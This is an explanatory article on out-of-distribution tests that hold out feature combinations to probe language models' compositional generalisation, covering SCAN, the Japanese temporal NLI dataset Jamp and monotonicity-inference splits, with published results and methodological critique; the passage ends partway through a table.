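# Out-of-distribution splits that test language models on unseen combinations of inputs

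## What a held-out-combination test is

A held-out-combination test checks whether a language model has learned a rule or only memorised examples. The evaluator chooses two or more features of a problem, such as the quantifier in a sentence and the kind of word that changes. The training data includes every value of each feature but leaves out certain combinations of values, which the evaluator keeps for the test. A model should handle these new combinations if it has learned how the features together determine the answer, but it can't solve them by recalling its training problems.

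Many of these tests use natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding how a hypothesis stands to a premise. Given the premise "Some puppies ran", a model has to label hypotheses like these:

- "Some dogs ran" is an entailment, because it must be true if the premise is.
- "No puppies ran" is a contradiction.
- "Some puppies ran in the park" is neutral, because the premise leaves it open.

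### Training, testing and the split

Most current models learn such a task by pretraining on general text and then fine-tuning on labelled examples of that task. Smaller experiments skip pretraining and train a network from scratch. Either way, the evaluator needs a split, which divides the dataset into problems for training and problems for testing.

Data are usually split at random, which makes the test in-distribution. The test problems are new, but they come from the same source as the training problems and resemble them statistically. In *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, Arjovsky (2019) gives the example of a translation system trained on United Nations documents and tested on other United Nations documents. The test would be out-of-distribution if it instead used requests from ordinary users, which have more colloquial phrasing and different word frequencies.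 Arjovsky adds that nobody can solve out-of-distribution problems in general. A system can't generalise from training data to test data that bear no relation to them, so every such test rests on an assumption about what stays the same.

In a held-out-combination test the thing that stays the same is the rule. Let *a* and *b* be values of two features, say the quantifier "no" and the deletion of an adjective. The pair is a held-out combination when

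$$P_{train}(a) > 0, \quad P_{train}(b) > 0, \quad \text{but} \quad P_{train}(a,b) = 0$$

where *P*<sub>train</sub> is the share of training problems that have the feature or features in question. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, state the condition with sets. The combinations in training and test must not overlap, while every basic element in the test, and every rule for combining elements, must also occur in training. The clause about rules is a real addition. Without it an evaluator could test two familiar features that interact in a way no training problem illustrates, and failure there would be no surprise.

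### A small grid

The grid below is a small example in the style of *Do Neural Models Learn Systematicity of Monotonicity Inference in Natural Language?* (Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues, 2020). Each row is a quantifier and each column is a replacement. The cell for "some" and "dogs → animals" stands for the premise "Some dogs ran" and the hypothesis "Some animals ran".

| | dogs → animals | animals → dogs | small dogs → dogs | dogs → small dogs |
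|---|---|---|---|---|
| some | entailment | neutral | entailment | neutral |
| no | neutral | entailment | neutral | entailment |
| at least three | entailment | neutral | held out | held out |
| at most three | neutral | entailment | held out | held out |

The rule is that a true sentence with "some" or "at least three" stays true when a phrase is replaced with a more general one, while a true sentence with "no" or "at most three" stays true when a phrase is replaced with a more specific one. A model that has learned this rule fills the third row with entailment and neutral and the fourth with neutral and entailment, and gets all four cells right.

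A model that memorizes cells has to answer a held-out one from the most similar cells it has seen. For "at least three small dogs ran", the same row has one entailment and one neutral, and so does the same column, so the model can only guess and should get about half the cells right. The labels need to be balanced because if every "at most three" problem in training had been neutral, a model could have answered from the quantifier alone and, on some held-out cells, appeared to have learned the rule.

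The standard measure is the generalisation gap, which is a trained model's accuracy on seen problems minus its accuracy on unseen problems. A problem is "seen" if its combination appeared in training. The sentences are new in both groups, so a seen problem might have "slept" where the training problem had "ran". The rule learner has a gap of zero. The cell-storing learner scores 100% on seen problems and about 50% on unseen ones, a gap of 50 points. Arjovsky uses "gap" more broadly, for the difference between performance on the training experience and on new situations. That would mix memorising particular sentences with failing to combine features, which the narrower definition separates. The gap should be reported with both accuracies, since a model that guesses everywhere also has a gap of zero.

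### Systematicity, productivity and other kinds of shift

The grid tests systematicity, the ability to apply known parts and rules in new combinations. Productivity is the separate ability to handle problems longer or more deeply nested than any in training. Yanaka and colleagues test systematicity by withholding pairings of quantifiers and replacements from training. They test productivity by training on sentences with few embedded clauses and testing on sentences with more, such as "Some animals which chased some cats which followed some dogs ran". A model can do well on one and fail the other completely, so a score that averages over both is hard to interpret.

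Researchers also use "out-of-distribution" for tests that have little to do with combinations. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, drew up a taxonomy, known as GenBench, that sorts generalisation experiments along five axes:

- the motivation for the experiment;
- the type of generalisation, for instance compositional, across domains, or robustness to accidental patterns in the data;
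- the type of shift, meaning what changes statistically between the two sets of data;
- the source of the shift, from naturally different texts to wholly generated ones;
- the locus, meaning the stages (pretraining, training, testing) between which the shift falls.

A held-out-combination test is compositional on the second axis and a covariate shift on the third, meaning that the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input does not. For example, "at most three" means the same in the test as in training. The evaluator usually generates the data or splits an existing corpus by a chosen property.

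A change of topic, such as from product reviews to biomedical text, tests generalisation across domains, and the shift occurs naturally. Moving between NLI datasets collected by different people is also a natural shift, which Hupkes and colleagues treat mainly as a matter of robustness. In adversarial rewording, someone writes or generates test items to defeat a shortcut they suspect the model of using, and leaves the training data unchanged. All of these tests can expose a weak model. But when the topic or source changes, vocabulary, style and sentence length tend to change together, so a drop in accuracy is hard to attribute to any one of them. A held-out combination gives the evaluator much closer control over what changes.

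The control makes the tests less realistic. Hupkes and colleagues classified 619 experiments from 449 papers and found that compositional generalisation is mostly tested on fully generated data, which only 11% of all the experiments used. They also knew of little evidence that models which do well at composition perform better on natural language tasks. The fifth axis complicates the test for pretrained models, because the definition above refers to training data and an evaluator who controls the fine-tuning set may not know which combinations occurred in pretraining.

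### From a philosophical argument to SCAN

The method descends from a dispute about whether neural networks of the kind popular in the 1980s could explain human thought. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that they could not. Their argument rests on systematicity, the observation that the ability to think one thought brings with it the ability to think related ones. Someone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. We would expect this if thoughts have parts and a structure, as sentences do, but nothing requires it in a network that merely associates inputs with outputs. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind is not a connectionist system at the cognitive level.

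Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* that Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed only that associative learning cannot guarantee systematic behavior, not that no network could ever behave systematically. Their claim is often retold as stronger than this, but one good test score does not refute what Fodor and Pylyshyn argued.

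Researchers tested small networks on this point over the next three decades, with mixed results. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017; published 2018) then turned the argument into a benchmark called SCAN, which pairs commands in simplified English with sequences of actions. "Jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. Thirteen words and a small grammar yield 20,910 commands.

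On a random split, with 80% of the commands in training, the best recurrent network (a type that reads a sequence word by word) got 99.8% of the test commands right. The "add primitive" split tests held-out combinations. The network trains on every command, simple or composed, for actions other than "jump". It also trains on "jump" by itself, repeated until it makes up about a tenth of all training presentations. So it sees "jump", "run" and "run twice" in training, but never "jump twice". The test consists of all the composed commands with "jump", and the best network got 1.2% of them right.

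When Lake and Baroni ran the same design with "turn left" as the isolated command, the best network reached 90.3%. The two splits are alike by the formal definition, but they differ in their outputs. LTURN appears throughout the training data because "walk left" and many other commands require it, whereas JUMP appears only as the output for the bare command "jump". A held-out combination can thus be nearly trivial or nearly impossible, depending on what else the training data contain. Even on the "turn left" split, the network made odd errors. In a typical run, it solved "jump right and turn left twice" but missed "jump right and turn left".

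SCAN also has a productivity test. Models train on commands that need up to 22 actions and are tested on commands that need 24 to 48. The best result was 20.8%.

### How later models did on SCAN

SCAN is now mainly of historical interest, but its later scores show how heavily results depend on the way a model learns the task. Better recurrent networks raised the "jump" score only to 12.5%, according to the review *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019). The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, did not help by itself. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, report a 99.27% error rate on the "jump" split for a standard transformer, and small transformers trained from scratch scored zero in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026).

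A different training regime did help in the 2023 work. Lake and Baroni trained the transformer on a long stream of small tasks in which word meanings kept changing, so it had to work out each meaning from a few examples and use it at once. The error fell to 0.22% on the "jump" split but was 100% on the length split. This clearly separates systematicity, which the "jump" split tests, from productivity, which the length split tests.

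Lake and Baroni concluded that their results, which included a comparison with human learners, met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Willkomm and colleagues doubt this. They trained models by the same method on miniature invented languages and showed them two rules, one that reverses its arguments and one that keeps their order. When a query applied the rules alternately, three times over, the transformer could answer the inner and outer parts separately in at least 98.8% of cases, but it got at most 2.6% of the whole queries right. Every rule and sentence length was within the range of its training. This is strong evidence that the model had not learned to apply rules in general, though how people would do on the same queries is unknown.

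In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) tested a version of GPT-3, a large pretrained model, on SCAN's length split. They put a handful of worked examples in the prompt and did no further training. The model scored 16.7% with plain examples and 16.2% with chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps. The score rose to 99.7% when the prompt also showed how to break a long command into short ones and solve them in order. The model could evidently carry out every step, but Zhou and colleagues supplied the decomposition by example and chose the examples to cover the meaning of all SCAN commands. The result is therefore weaker evidence about whether a model finds the rule unaided.

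Fine-tuning on the SCAN training set gives much lower scores, even with modern models. Fu and Liu fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, in versions with seven to eight billion parameters. Qwen scored 78% on the "turn left" split and 18% on the length split, and Llama scored 69% and 12%. Lake and Baroni's best small recurrent networks had done better on both splits. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for a correct final output, improved all four scores, but the best length score was only 23%.

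### What a failure can mean

A model may score low on unseen combinations for several reasons, and an inability to learn rules is only one of them. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) warn that a hard test may target something a model cannot capture, or may expose a blind spot in its training set. To distinguish the two, they fine-tune the model on a small amount of data from the hard test and measure it again. If the test is no longer hard, the original training data were probably the problem. In their experiments, some well-known NLI and question-answering tests stopped being hard after slight exposure, and others stayed hard. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) adds another possible cause, artefacts, which are accidental links between a surface feature and the correct label.

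Lake and Baroni had tried something similar on SCAN by adding a few composed "jump" commands to the training set. The network got 38.3% of the remaining commands right with 8 added commands, 77.8% with 16, and 88.4% with 32. So the network could learn the combinations, and its original failure was partly due to the data. But a learner that had extracted the rule for "twice" from "run" and "walk" would hardly have needed dozens of examples with "jump", and the gradual improvement suggests that the network was growing familiar with the commands more than discovering a rule.

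The test itself can also be flawed. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) found that simpler models did better on SCAN, as predicted, and proposed a reversed version, from actions back to commands, as a more realistic task. Lake and Baroni also questioned the "jump" split. Nothing in its training data shows that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, and they granted that the setup may be too opaque for a computational model. If so, the split is unfair because the training data do not determine the correct answers, and a wrong answer to "jump twice" is weak evidence against the network.

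## Training on distant dates and testing on close ones

*JAMP* (Sugimoto, Onoe and Yanaka, 2023) builds the same kind of test as SCAN from ordinary Japanese sentences about time. Its dataset, Jamp, has 9,750 NLI problems for training and 344 for testing. In one of its splits, a model trains on dates that usually lie years apart and is tested on ordering dates that may be only hours apart. The same rule covers both, but the model rarely needs more than the rule's first step in training.

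### From a template to a problem

Sugimoto and colleagues started from JSeM, a collection of Japanese inference problems written by experts. They took the problems about time and removed the nouns, verbs and time expressions, which left templates with empty slots. Each template has one or more premises, a hypothesis and a condition that fixes the label. Here is one of them, put into English:

| | Template | A problem made from it |
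|---|---|---|
| Premise | *agent_1* has *verb_1* *noun_1* within *interval_1* | Ellen has achieved her goal within six years |
| Hypothesis | *agent_1* has *verb_1* *noun_1* within *interval_2* | Ellen has achieved her goal within five years |
| Label | if *interval_1* ≤ *interval_2* then entailment, else neutral | neutral |

The template needs a condition because the label depends on the numbers. Someone who achieved a goal within five years also achieved it within six, but someone who achieved it within six may have taken more than five. With the condition, a program can fill the slots thousands of times and compute each label automatically.

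The program first picks a verb from a dictionary of 110,000 Japanese predicates, which lists the nouns that occur with each one in a corpus of 10 billion sentences. It then picks nouns that fit the verb, so that "arrive" gets an airport or a hotel as its destination, and takes the subject from a handmade list of first names. Next, it adds the time expressions. An interval is a whole number from one to nine with a unit (years, months, days or hours). A time point is a random moment between the start of 2000 and the end of 2020, written in one of ten formats. Four formats use a single unit, and six combine neighbouring units, such as month-day or year-month-day-hour. Finally, the program evaluates the condition and attaches the label.

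Sugimoto and colleagues generated the same number of problems for each pairing of a template with a label, so the three labels are about equally common. They also wrote extra templates where a JSeM problem would have linked a word to a label. In one original problem, the premises are that Smith left before Jones and Jones left before Anderson, which entail the hypothesis that Smith left before Anderson. The added version keeps both premises but changes the hypothesis to "Smith left after Anderson", which contradicts them.

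Automatic filling produces some strange sentences, such as "Charlie sucked ink" and "Walter changed in character". Sugimoto and colleagues had three graduate students judge every test sentence and threw out about 40% of them. They did not check the training sentences, which are therefore noisier, but this should affect seen and unseen problems about equally. In a further check of 100 test problems, every label was as intended. Some labels were debatable, because "I read a book for three hours" can mean exactly three hours, about three or at least three. A model could therefore lose a few points by choosing a different but reasonable reading.

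### What the three splits hold out

Jamp's test set always contains both seen and unseen problems. The evaluator determines which are unseen by choosing which problems to remove from the training data.

| Split | Training data | Unseen problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tense fragment | basic patterns of inference | harder variants of those patterns |
| Time format | single units only (FORMAT_HARD), or some two-unit formats as well (FORMAT_EASY) | longer formats, up to year-month-day-hour |
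| Time span | dates chosen at random from 21 years | dates chosen to lie close together |

Jamp has 46 tense fragments, which are patterns of temporal inference. One basic pattern uses "before" twice. If Mallett left before Eve, and Eve left before Charlie, then Mallett left before Charlie. Its harder variant mixes "before" and "after". If Marvin studied abroad before Peggy and after Carol, then Peggy studied abroad after Carol. In other pairs, the two variants look equally hard, and Sugimoto and colleagues simply chose one as basic. For example, the training data includes "Mallett is stating his thinking", which entails that he is stating it now, while only the test includes "Isaac was visiting the bar", which leaves open whether he is visiting it now. The split has two versions, FRAGMENT_EASY and FRAGMENT_HARD, and the hard one has fewer fragments in training and a larger share of challenging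 problems.

The time-format split tests whether a model has learned that the year takes precedence over the month, the month over the day, and the day over the hour. In FORMAT_EASY, the training data include year-month, month-day and day-hour dates, the minimum needed to show all three relations. In FORMAT_HARD, the training data show none of them. The test dates have more parts than the training dates, so this split tests something closer to productivity than to systematicity.

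### Why close dates are harder

To order two dates, a reader compares the years. If the years are equal, the months decide, then the days, then the hours. Write a date as $d = (u_1, u_2, u_3, u_4)$, for year, month, day and hour. Then

$$d < d' \iff u_k < u'_k, \quad \text{where } k = \min\{i : u_i \neq u'_i\}$$

The number *k* is how many units a reader has to compare, starting with the year, to find the first difference between two times. For 1:00 on January 1, 2010 and 10:00 on October 10, 2020, *k* is 1 because the years differ. For 1:00 and 10:00 on January 1, 2010, *k* is 4 because the year, month and day match and the hours differ.

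Jamp labels problems with close dates SHORT and those with unconstrained dates RANDOM. To make a SHORT problem, the program chooses all the time points from a window that starts at a random moment. The window's length is a third of the next unit up from the smallest one in the date format. If the smallest unit is the hour, the window is a third of a day, or eight hours. It is about ten days for formats that end in days and four months for those that end in months. Intervals in SHORT problems run from one to three instead of one to nine.

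In one SHORT problem, Frank has been trying a craft since 7:00 on September 11, 2015, and it is now 10:00 on the same day. The hypothesis that he was trying it at 5:00 that day contradicts these premises, but only the hours show this. In a RANDOM problem of the same form, Walter has been staying at his parents' house since August 2002, it is now May 2013, and the hypothesis concerns May 2018. The years alone show that this date is in the future, so the answer is neutral.

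How often does a RANDOM problem require more than the year? The range from 2000 to 2020 has 21 years, so two independent random dates share a year about 1 time in 21. It has 252 months, so they share both year and month about 1 time in 252. Six of the years are leap years, which makes 7,671 days, and the dates fall on the same day about 1 time in 7,671. Subtracting each figure from the one before gives the share of pairs that each unit decides:

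| Deciding unit | What the two dates share | Share of random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Year | nothing needed | 95.2% |
| Month | year | 4.4% |
| Day | year and month | 0.38% |
| Hour | year, month and day | 0.012% |

Even if each of the 9,750 training problems contained one pair of full dates, only about one pair would fall on the same day. Only one format in ten runs from year to hour, so the training data may contain no such pair. Jamp balances its labels, which favours some orderings of the dates over others and shifts these figures slightly. A model that looked only at the year, and guessed when the years were equal, would order about 97.6% of random pairs of full dates correctly, so training would barely penalise it. On SHORT problems with full dates, it would almost always have to guess, because about eight pairs in nine fall on the same day and most of the rest straddle midnight.

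This makes the time-span split similar to the held-out combinations defined earlier. Two random dates share a month 1 time in 12 and a day of the month about 1 time in 31, so training includes many examples of each kind of agreement. It almost never includes two dates that agree in year, month and day together, because such pairs are rare enough that no one had to remove them by hand.

Smaller units decide the order more often in the shorter formats, because most of them leave out the larger units that usually settle it. Two random dates written only as day and hour, such as "the 15th at 9:00", have the same day number about 1 time in 31, so the hour decides roughly 250 times as often as it does for full dates. Month-day dates tie on the month 1 time in 12, and year-month dates tie on the year 1 time in 21. If the ten formats are equally common, the training data should contain a few dozen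 examples of each kind of tie. A model can therefore learn each tie-break separately, and the split tests whether it can perform them in sequence. This also affects whether the split is fair, which depends on what the training data determine.

### Results on the encoders of 2023

Sugimoto and colleagues tested six encoders, models that read a text and output a label without writing anything. They used the base and large sizes of Japanese BERT, Japanese RoBERTa and the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa. They trained each model five times per split. The table gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation over the five runs. Its tense-fragment columns show results for FRAGMENT_EASY.

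| Model | All training data | Tense fragment, seen | Tense fragment, unseen | Time span, seen | Time span, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | .891 ± .02 | .879 ± .01 | .405 ± .04 | .757 ± .03 | .662 ± .05 |
| BERT-large | .955 ± .01 | .969 ± .01 | .457 ± .03 | .912 ± .01 | .876 ± .04 |
| RoBERTa-base | .914 ± .02 | .898 ± .03 | .388 ± .02 | .749 ± .06 | .669 ± .05 |
| RoBERTa-large | .937 ± .03 | .970 ± .01 | .445 ± .03 | .819 ± .13 | .799 ± .11 |
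| XLM-RoBERTa-base | .768 ± .05 | .683 ± .01 | .238 ± .01 | .553 ± .06 | .553 ± .06 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | .941 ± .01 | .952 ± .02 | .455 ± .04 | .761 ± .08 | .735 ± .09 |

On the time-span split, BERT-base fell by 9.5 points on close dates and BERT-large by 3.6. Sugimoto and colleagues concluded that the large models, but not the base models, can generalise the method for ordering dates. The claim about large models looks right, at least for BERT-large. A model that relied on the year could hardly have reached .876 on SHORT problems, so BERT-large must have either learned the tie-breaks or already known them.

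The contrast between sizes is less certain. The multilingual base model has a gap of exactly zero, but only because it did equally badly on both groups. The test set is also small. If a hundred of its problems were SHORT, the choice of those hundred would alone add an uncertainty of three to five points, which doesn't show up in repeated training runs on the same problems. The published spreads for the gap, however, may be too large. For RoBERTa-large the gap is .020 ± .17, the figure one gets by treating seen and unseen accuracy as independent. But both come from the same five trained models, and a run that goes badly on one group probably goes badly on the other, which would make the true spread of the gap smaller than .17.

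The tense-fragment results are much clearer. BERT-large dropped from .969 to .457, and all six models lost between 44 and 53 points. Sugimoto and colleagues also tested models trained on other NLI datasets but never on Jamp. These models scored between .411 and .488 on the whole test set, with BERT-large at .440. So training on the basic patterns seems to have barely helped the models on the harder variants. Model size didn't help much either. On FRAGMENT_HARD, RoBERTa-large did better than RoBERTa-base on both groups, but its gap was wider, at 58.5 points against 53.3.

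The errors suggest a reason. RoBERTa-large trained on problems like this one:

- Premises: Ivan always submits his drawings late. He submitted a drawing at 16:00 on November 28, 2011.
- Hypothesis: Ivan submitted his drawing late at 22:00 on November 28, 2011.

The answer is neutral, since nothing establishes that he submitted one at 22:00. The unseen variant adds a negation:

- Premises: Dave always visits the apartment late. He visited it at 14:00 on May 11, 2002.
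- Hypothesis: Dave visited the apartment at 0:00 on February 1, 2012 without delay.

This is a contradiction, because someone who is always late never visits without delay. RoBERTa-large answered "neutral" again. Sugimoto and colleagues found the same pattern in the other fragments it failed on, where the unseen problem closely resembled a training problem with a different label, and the model gave the training problem's label. The multilingual base model's score of .238 also fits this explanation, because random guessing among three labels would give about .333, and a model can only score well below that if something leads it to the wrong label.

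### Two odd results

The time-format split produced the opposite of the expected gap. Under FORMAT_EASY, five of the six models did better on unseen formats than on seen ones.

| Model | FORMAT_EASY, seen | FORMAT_EASY, unseen | FORMAT_HARD, seen | FORMAT_HARD, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | .839 ± .02 | .897 ± .03 | .800 ± .02 | .761 ± .04 |
| BERT-large | .920 ± .02 | .970 ± .02 | .922 ± .01 | .893 ± .02 |
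| RoBERTa-base | .832 ± .03 | .846 ± .04 | .754 ± .08 | .677 ± .12 |
| RoBERTa-large | .914 ± .03 | .967 ± .02 | .907 ± .01 | .884 ± .01 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-base | .690 ± .09 | .678 ± .06 | .607 ± .02 | .541 ± .01 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | .883 ± .05 | .935 ± .06 | .862 ± .06 | .783 ± .08 |

Novelty can't make a problem easier, so the unseen problems were presumably easier to begin with, perhaps because long dates leave less to interpret. When a problem mentions only "22:00" and "3:00", the reader has to assume that both times belong to the same day, whereas a full date states the day. The two groups aren't matched in difficulty, and a positive gap elsewhere in Jamp could be partly due to a similar mismatch.

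For this split, Sugimoto and colleagues therefore compared the two training sets rather than seen and unseen problems. Adding the two-unit formats raised accuracy on unseen formats by 8 to 17 points, while accuracy on seen formats changed by at most 8 points. This is good evidence that the models learned something general from the two-unit dates. The comparison would be cleaner if both training sets were tested on the same unseen problems, but Sugimoto and colleagues don't specify whether they were.

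They also inferred from the drop under FORMAT_HARD that the models had no prior knowledge of how the units rank, but that is too strong, because BERT-large scored .893 on combined formats after training on single units alone. It may have learned the ranking before this training, or it may have compared only the first unit of each date, which gives the right answer for most random pairs.

The second oddity is that the models scored lower on seen time-span problems, which have random dates like those in their training set, than they did when they trained on everything. BERT-base fell from .891 to .757 and XLM-RoBERTa-large from .941 to .761. Part of the drop may come from the smaller training set, since the split removes every SHORT problem. Part may come from different test problems, because .891 is an average over all 344 of them and .757 covers only a subset. In either case, BERT-base lost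 13 points for reasons unrelated to unseen combinations, which is more than the 9.5-point gap the split was meant to measure.

### What became of Jamp

Jamp is still in use, but mostly without its splits. It is one of the NLI tasks in llm-jp-eval, a set of Japanese benchmarks described in *LLM-jp* (2024). The Open Japanese LLM Leaderboard runs it with four examples in the prompt, according to Hugging Face's *Introduction to the Open Leaderboard for Japanese LLMs* (2024). *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) uses it, among other tasks, to track models' performance during pretraining. In these settings Jamp yields one overall score, which doesn't show how accuracy differs between close and distant dates.

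*PLaMo-100B* (2024) compared some general-purpose models on Jamp, and their scores were modest. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4 got 59%, GPT-3.5 Turbo 47%, and Swallow-70B, a model adapted to Japanese, 48%. With four examples, Swallow-70B got only 32%. The encoders not trained on Jamp scored in much the same range, and the fine-tuned ones scored much higher.

Newer Japanese models may have trained on Jamp itself. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes an open family of models whose post-training data included a collection called Jaster. Jamp is probably part of that data, because it appears among the Jaster tasks in the PLaMo-100B comparison. When LLM-jp-4's developers also used a dataset for evaluation, they trained only on its training portion, which is normal good practice. But Jamp's full training portion contains SHORT dates and challenging tense fragments, so nothing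 in the test counts as unseen for a model that has trained on all of it.

### Tense and date order in newer models

The nearest recent parallel to the tense-fragment problems is *LLMs Struggle with NLI for Perfect Aspect* (2025), which tests inferences about the perfect ("has left" rather than "left") in Chinese and Japanese. On the Japanese problems, GPT-4 and Llama-70B both scored 72.3%, Claude 3.5 scored over ten points higher, and Swallow-27B scored 42.7%. Llama-8B got 92.6% of the Chinese entailment problems right but only 13.5% of the other Chinese problems, so it must have answered "entailment" almost regardless of the tense. This shortcut is cruder than the one RoBERTa-large used on Jamp, but both ignore the small words that change the label.

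Distance in time still matters. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) asked models which of two historical events came first. GPT-4 was right 53.5% of the time for events in the same year, 70.1% for events ten years apart and 86.6% for events a century apart. This resembles Jamp's result on a larger scale, but the questions contained no dates, so the model had to recall them. GPT-4 could name the right year for 77% of events and the right day for 56%, so its errors on close events may come from imprecise recall as much as from faulty comparison. Recall doesn't explain all the errors, however, because Llama 3.1 named the right year for 53% of events but ordered events at chance level whatever the distance.

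Two other studies deal with written-out dates. Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave 20 models questions on date arithmetic, time zones and before-and-after relations in five languages. They also tested how well a simple linear formula could recover the year, month and day from the models' internal states. In English and Chinese, models whose states put time in a clean numerical order tended to answer more questions correctly (correlations of .77 and .75). The link was usually strongest for years, and weaker and less regular for months and days. If models represent years more neatly than months and days, close dates should be harder for them, as they were in Jamp. But the finding is only a correlation, and Bhatia and colleagues didn't test close dates separately.

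Accuracy in that study was low. GPT-4o averaged 62.7%, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 scored 16.8%, about the same as the 0.6-billion-parameter version. The models had to answer directly, without examples of step-by-step reasoning, so their ranking probably reflects that set-up more than their ability to reason about dates.

The other study, *Date Fragments* (2025), compares accuracy across time periods. Accuracy was higher for dates in 2000–2009 than for earlier ones, peaked for 2010–2025, and was poor for dates after 2025. This is partly because models split text into pieces called tokens, and split some dates more awkwardly than others. But the calendar's rules are the same in 2035 as in 2015, so a model that had fully learned them should be less sensitive to the period.

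### Date arithmetic in newer models

Date arithmetic asks for a new date, such as the date 1,000 days from now, instead of a comparison. *SPAN* (Miao, Fu and Wei, 2025) made this harder by asking for the answer in a different calendar, such as the Hebrew or the Chinese lunar one. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 34.5% accuracy, and they too did worse on future dates. A system that let a model write code and look up calendar conversions reached 95.31%. Evidently, the models could work out what to calculate but made mistakes in the calculation or in recalling how the calendars line up.

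*Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) tests reasoning models on date arithmetic of increasing difficulty. The questions start with years and months, then add days, then express the whole duration in days, and finally double and triple it. The longer durations resemble a productivity test, but without control over the training data, it is unclear whether they are longer than those the models trained on.

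The most recent of these studies, *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), does train models. Its benchmark covers the irregularities of clocks and calendars, such as the spring night when one minute after 1:59 is 3:00. After training on 60,011 generated problems, four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters scored between 74.6% and 86.6% on new problems from the same generators. For a second test, GPT-5 Pro wrote 500 problems of the same types in more natural wording, and people checked them. Three of the four models have usable results on this test, and their scores fell to between 36.6% and 45.2%. GPT-5-nano, with no fine-tuning, scored 76.9% on a sample of the generated problems and 73.2% on the natural ones.

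The form of the answers could account for up to five points of that drop, because in 25 of the 500 natural problems the expected answer is a date where the generated problems use a week number. With eight examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B scored 42.2% on the natural problems and Phi-4 scored 46.4%. After fine-tuning on all 60,011 problems, they scored lower, at 39.6% and 36.6%, so much of what these two models gained from fine-tuning was evidently tied to the wording of the templates.

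None of these newer studies holds out combinations, and most involve no training at all. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* uses the same generators for its training problems and its generated test problems, so that test is in-distribution. Its natural problems differ from both sets in wording, length and context at once. The studies also don't cover the strongest models of 2026. Even the November 2026 paper used small, inexpensive models such as GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Current models can often order and add dates that the encoders of 2023 got wrong, but these results don't establish whether a model trained only on distant dates would learn to order close ones.

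## Holding out pairings of quantifiers and word replacements

Yanaka and colleagues chose every missing combination in their 2020 test of quantifiers and word replacements, whereas the missing combinations in Jamp's time-span split depend partly on chance.

### Upward and downward quantifiers

If a quantifier is upward monotone, like "some", replacing a phrase with a more general one keeps a true sentence true ("Some puppies ran" entails "Some dogs ran"). If it is downward monotone, like "no", replacing a phrase with a more specific one keeps a true sentence true ("No cats ran" entails "No small cats ran").

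A quantifier combines with a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and its direction can differ between them. According to *Can recursive neural tensor networks learn logical reasoning?* (2013), "no" is downward for both phrases, "some" and "two" are upward for both, and "most" is upward for the verb phrase only. "Most dogs ran" entails "Most dogs moved", but not "Most animals ran" or "Most small dogs ran".

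Yanaka and colleagues avoided such mixed cases. Their upward quantifiers are "some", "a few", "at least three" and "more than three", and their downward ones are "no", "few", "at most three" and "less than three". Neural networks should learn these quantifiers fairly easily, since *Cognitive Thermometers* (2026) reports that the more monotone a quantifier is, the more easily networks learn its meaning.

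The protocol has seven kinds of replacement:

| Replacement | More specific phrase | More general phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Hyponym | dogs | animals |
| Adjective | small dogs | dogs |
| Preposition | dogs in the park | dogs |
| Relative clause | dogs which ate dinner | dogs |
| Adverb | ran quickly | ran |
| Conjunction | ran and barked | ran |
| Disjunction | ran | ran or walked |

The longer phrase is usually more specific, but adding "or walked" makes a phrase more general, so a model that only compares lengths will get the disjunctions wrong.

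Let *s*(*q*) be +1 for an upward quantifier and −1 for a downward one, and let *g*(*c*) be +1 for a change to a more general phrase and −1 for a change to a more specific one. Then

$$\text{the premise entails the hypothesis} \iff s(q)\,g(c) = +1$$

Reversing either factor reverses the answer, so a model has to take both into account.

### Building the training and test sets

Yanaka and colleagues generated their own training data because ordinary NLI datasets contain few inferences of this kind. When they trained BERT on MultiNLI, a large general dataset, it scored 84.6% on MultiNLI's own problems but 46.9% on their simplest monotonicity problems, where guessing gives 50%. BERT may have failed only because it had never had a chance to learn the rule.

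Their procedure goes as follows:

1. A small grammar generates premises from the eight quantifiers, ten nouns and ten verbs.
2. A program replaces one phrase to make the hypothesis and labels the pair as entailment or non-entailment, with equal numbers of each.
3. The evaluator picks one quantifier *q* and one kind of replacement *r*. The model trains on *q* with all seven replacements, and on all eight quantifiers with *r*.
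4. The test consists of all the other pairings.

Write *D*<sub>1</sub><sup>A,B</sup> for the problems that combine a quantifier from set *A* with a replacement from set *B*, where the 1 means that the sentences have no embedded clauses. With *Q* for all the quantifiers and *R* for all the replacements, the first training set and test set are

$$S_1 = D_1^{\{q\},R} \cup D_1^{Q,\{r\}}, \qquad T_1 = D_1^{Q\setminus\{q\},\,R\setminus\{r\}}$$

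Suppose *q* is "some" and *r* is the hyponym replacement. In this part of the grid, "yes" means entailment:

| | dogs → animals | small dogs → dogs | ran → ran quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| some | train: yes | train: yes | train: no |
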